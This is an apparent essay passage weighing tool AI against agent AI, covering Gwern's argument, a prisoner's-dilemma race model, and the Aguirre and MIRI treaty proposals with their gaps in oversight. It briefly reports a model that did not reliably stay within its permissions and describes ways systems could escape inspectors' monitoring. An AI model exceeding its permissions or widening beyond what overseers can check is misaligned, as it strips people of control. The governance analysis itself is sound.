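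The argument about intelligence is less obvious. Gwern counts as an action any choice that affects what a system computes or learns next, and he finds such choices at several levels:

- While it answers a question, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
- During training, it can choose which examples to study and how much to change after each one.
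- It can ask for new data, such as more photographs of cats if it has seen 99 dogs and one cat.
- It can help to choose its own design, such as the number of layers.
- It can try things in the outside world and learn from the results.

A system that chooses which data to collect can need much less of it. Suppose a system has to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, to within one degree. With measurements at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand. If it chooses the temperatures itself, it can start at 512 degrees, see whether the alloy melts, and halve the remaining range each time, so that ten measurements are enough. Gwern cites theoretical results with this pattern, in which, for an acceptable error ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε when they arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε) when the system chooses them.

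Some skills are almost impossible to learn except by acting and seeing the results. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably not include a successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection could never learn what one looks like. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself.

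Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, and better whenever acting helps. An agent can always decide to do nothing except report its conclusions, in which case it is a tool. He adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

### Does the argument apply to narrow AI?

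Gwern's proof compares tools and agents only by how well they perform. People who want tool AI accept somewhat worse performance in exchange for safety, just as parents may want a speed limiter on a teenager's car even though a car without one can also be driven slowly. The proof does not show how much performance is lost by choosing a tool.

His evidence about intelligence also relies on a very broad idea of action. A network that chooses which corner of a photograph to examine poses no danger, and a developer can allow this while forbidding the system to send an email. Most of the choices on his list are similarly harmless. AlphaGo took real actions, but only on a Go board. Developers can also build systems that do more than give advice but don't act without limits. A trading firm, for example, can let its program act without approval while tightly limiting the orders it may place.

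Some of Gwern's critics go further and argue that large models get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed collection of text, without needing to act. Language models did become very general this way before they were good agents. But people wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, and a model that predicts it well can also imitate someone pursuing a goal. Gwern thought the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could do this. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to turn such models into much better agents, which fits his view fairly well.

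The larger problem here is that agents can be narrow, as driverless cars are. Even if Gwern is right that agents will replace tools everywhere, each one might still be limited to a single job. He mentions that Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

Part of Gwern's argument does concern scope. He sees no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings, and thinks a program can do more if it can model and control more of those surroundings. A program that plans delivery routes would do better if it could also predict the weather, negotiate with drivers and reorder stock. Its owner therefore has a reason to add each of these abilities, which would make the system both broader and more independent.

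A tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that calls its own argument "somewhat weaker", considers a tool that must find the best plan using the resources its controller owns, which include the AI itself. Suppose a hospital director asks how to shorten waiting times with the staff and equipment she has. The best plan may well be to let the AI run the appointments. If she agrees, the tool has become an agent, although she did nothing reckless and the AI did not deceive her.

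### Cars without brakes

Defenders of narrow AI reply that developers will build the most powerful AI they can control and stop there, because power without control is useless. A car without brakes might go faster than one with brakes, they say, but nobody would buy it.

The usual answer is that developers will build the most powerful AI they *think* they can control, but they may be wrong. A car manufacturer that is wrong about its brakes finds out when a few customers crash, and other people then stop buying the car. Developers could not learn this way from an AI failure that killed everyone.

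Manufacturers can also test brakes before they sell the car. Developers test AI too, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict, before training a new model, what it will be able to do. A developer may reason that because it controlled the last model, it can control the next one. OpenAI believed in July that its agents could not reach one another or the internet.

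The comparison works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage, because few customers would buy an accounting agent that regularly emptied their bank accounts. It is a poor guide to faults that stay hidden until they do enormous damage. It is also an argument for making AI controllable rather than keeping it narrow. Good brakes made people willing to drive faster and further, and a company that trusts its safeguards will probably be more willing to broaden its system.

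### An example with two companies

Suppose two competing companies each choose whether to keep their AI narrow or make it broad. If both stay narrow, each earns 3. If only one goes broad, it takes customers from the other and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both go broad, they are evenly matched but have spent a lot on the race, so each earns 2.

The two companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by building a broad system, whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival stays narrow, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival goes broad. So both build broad systems and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had stayed narrow.

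Suppose that each company expects a broad system to do 3 worth of damage to its own maker, through lawsuits, lost customers or something worse. If the rival stays narrow, a company then earns 1 by going broad and 3 by staying narrow. If the rival goes broad, it earns −1 by going broad and 1 by staying narrow. Staying narrow is better in both cases, so the race never starts. The comparison with cars assumes this situation.

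A catastrophe would be different again, because it would harm both companies no matter which of them caused it. Suppose that a broad system costs both companies 3 if either one builds it, and that the damage happens only once. The table gives one company's result in all three versions:

| Expected damage | This company's choice | Rival stays narrow | Rival goes broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Narrow | 3 | 1 |
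| None | Broad | 4 | 2 |
| 3 for each company that goes broad | Narrow | 3 | 1 |
| 3 for each company that goes broad | Broad | 1 | −1 |
| 3 for both companies if either goes broad | Narrow | 3 | −2 |
| 3 for both companies if either goes broad | Broad | 1 | −1 |

In the last version, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it trusts its rival to stay narrow, it should stay narrow too. But if it is sure that the rival will go broad, it will suffer the damage anyway, so it does better to go broad as well and gain the customers. Both companies can understand the danger and still race because neither trusts the other. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him.

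The dispute about motives is therefore partly about whether developers foresee the damage and whether it would fall on them. In the example, a company gains 1 by going broad when there is no damage, so an expected loss of more than 1 is enough to stop it. Suppose it would lose 30 in a disaster. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects to lose 3 and stays narrow, while one that puts it at 2% expects to lose 0.6 and goes broad. The break-even point is a chance of about 3.3%. If ten companies make honest but different estimates, the most optimistic one can start the race on its own if its estimate is below that figure.

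Companies choose between narrow and broad systems more than once, and they can watch each other and change course. They also earn money from narrow products that a broad system might not replace.

### What developers have done so far

Google DeepMind's work on Olympiad mathematics is a good example of a developer moving from a narrow system to a more general one. In 2024, its specialised system AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini, with extra training in mathematics, solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished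 within the 4.5 hours that human contestants get.

General models also overtook specialised ones in finance and medicine. Bloomberg announced a language model for finance in March 2023, and within months researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several standard financial tests. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 by using carefully designed prompts and no extra medical training.

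These two examples are weaker evidence than they look, because neither model was narrow in the way that a chess engine is. About half of the training data for Bloomberg's model was general text, and Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with some additional medical training. The examples show that a broader and stronger model can outperform a broad one with some specialisation. They also suggest why a company would be tempted to build a general model. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and is useful in 100 fields, that is $10 million a field, and a separate model for each field has to compete with that.

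The change from chatbots to agents supports Gwern's argument most directly. ChatGPT could only reply with text when OpenAI released it in late 2022. By 2025, the leading companies were selling agents that could browse the web and write software, and customers wanted them.

Other systems have stayed narrow even though their developers had plenty of money and talent. AlphaFold's 2024 version covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, but nothing beyond molecules. The best AI weather models still predict only weather and closely related things. Driverless cars are a less clear case. They still only drive, but driving safely takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, and Waymo's researchers have experimented with a driving model built on Gemini.

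In finance, medicine and mathematics, people write most problems and answers in words, so general improvements to a language model also help there. Weather and protein models work with measurements, and their users want a number or a structure. Teaching a weather model law would cost money without improving its forecasts. Developers therefore seem to keep systems narrow when breadth brings no commercial benefit. That is reassuring for much of scientific AI, but it gives little reason to expect restraint where breadth is profitable.

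There has been some restraint even there. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is roughly what the comparison with cars predicts. OpenAI found a safety fault and held the product back, as a carmaker would with bad brakes, even though it gave up revenue and an advantage over its rivals.

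However, OpenAI showed this restraint only after it had trained the model. The problem was also how the model behaved, and OpenAI did not choose to fix it by narrowing the model's abilities. The decision is evidence that a leading company will delay a product it knows it cannot control, but it is little evidence that such a company will keep its systems narrow.

Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the third version of the two-company example, because a company that takes the danger seriously, and has said so publicly for years, decided that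 stopping alone was not worth it if others would carry on.

### Aguirre's proposal

In the two-company example, a binding rule could make it expensive to build a broad system, or assure each company that its rival would keep its systems narrow. Gwern also says the law might stop the move to agents. Two proposals from 2025 describe possible rules of this kind in some detail.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre says he thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence (performance at the level of a human expert). He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, with stricter rules for those that have two. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, so it would face fairly light rules. A driverless car would stay under existing car regulations. A very knowledgeable system that only answers questions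 would need registration, independent audits and a case for its safety.

Systems with all three properties would face much tougher requirements. Developers would need approval before training one, and would have to guarantee a low risk of major harm before releasing it. Aguirre would also ban any system that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train or that performs more than 10²⁰ a second in use, until countries agreed to lift the ban. The training total includes the operations that went into any larger model that supplied training data, so a developer could not avoid the limit by training a huge model and then copying its skills into a small one.

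He would define narrowness mainly through liability law. A company that built a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if the company had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The company could escape this stricter liability by showing that its system was narrow, meaning that the company had designed and trained it specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. An official agency or an accredited auditor would check the evidence.

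In the two-company example, this makes each company pay for the damage it causes, so keeping its system narrow becomes the better choice. The method works for harms that a company survives and a court can assess. Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a fine larger than a company's total value deters it no more than a fine equal to that value. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm, so he also wants licences and limits on computing power.

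Aguirre does not claim that narrow systems are safe. Asked whether society can manage all the AI he would permit, he answers "a clear…maybe". He suggests that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules even if it were narrow and took no actions. He also wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, because people can usually remove the safeguards.

### MIRI's draft agreement

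MIRI's proposal is a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as one example of what governments could agree to. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide.

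The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and slightly below what some near-frontier models used in 2025. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations. Between the two limits, they would have to hand over their code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Existing models could stay in use, but any further training of them would be limited to 10²³ operations.

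To enforce this, governments would find every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into facilities that inspectors can monitor. An unmonitored group of 16 could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

The draft treaty allows narrow AI in two ways. The coalition's technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main limit, though either the United States or China could veto an exemption. The treaty also permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". These exceptions are wider than the biology exception Yudkowsky offered in *TIME*.

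| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training that developers need not report | Up to 10²⁵ operations | Up to 10²² operations |
| Training that is off limits | Above 10²⁷ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations, with possible exemptions |
| What a narrow system gains | Ordinary liability and lighter rules | A possible exemption from the limits |
| Who decides what is narrow | An agency or accredited auditor | The coalition's technical body, subject to a veto |

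Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but they settled for limiting computing power because inspectors can measure it before training begins. Computing power is a fairly good guide to generality at present. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so AlphaFold would have needed about 2 × 10²⁰, far below the level that MIRI's inspectors would monitor. A narrow model for designing dangerous molecules might also fall below that level.

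Scher and colleagues admit that the draft has serious drawbacks. It would restrict research and give governments more power to monitor people, and it needs political support that did not exist when they wrote it. They argue that the alternative could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom.

### Where a system could widen unnoticed

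In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk about the treaty, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI. They could read the training data and check what kinds of output a system produces, but its abilities would be much harder to inspect.

In an exempt medical project, for example, inspectors could probably notice if a developer added millions of web pages to the training data, but they could not tell from approved data whether the model had begun to reason about people. MIRI's draft lets them request copies of the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying abilities, but this would help only with abilities that somebody had thought to test for.

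Better training methods would gradually weaken both MIRI's limits and the one Yudkowsky proposed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unreported training run of 10²² operations could produce a system that takes 10²⁴ today. They therefore want to restrict research too, but the boundary between permitted and forbidden research is hard to draw. A hospital laboratory that learns to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data has probably also found a way to train other models with less data, even if it didn't intend to.

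Developers can broaden what a system does without training it further. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting. Someone could turn an existing chatbot into an agent by giving it a web browser and a place to keep notes, without breaking any limit on training. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor what people do with models after training. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

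Scher and colleagues thought the gap was tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is now much harder to defend. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development work. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control its use as well as its training, which would be more intrusive. Governments would also have more existing models to monitor the longer they waited.

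Narrow systems can also become broad when people combine them. Aguirre encourages developers to build large systems from many limited parts, because people can follow what passes between the parts. No part would come close to general AI, but the whole might be general and highly capable. Drexler's services would work similarly. An agency that approved each part separately could miss what the combination can do, especially if a customer bought the parts from different companies and then combined them.
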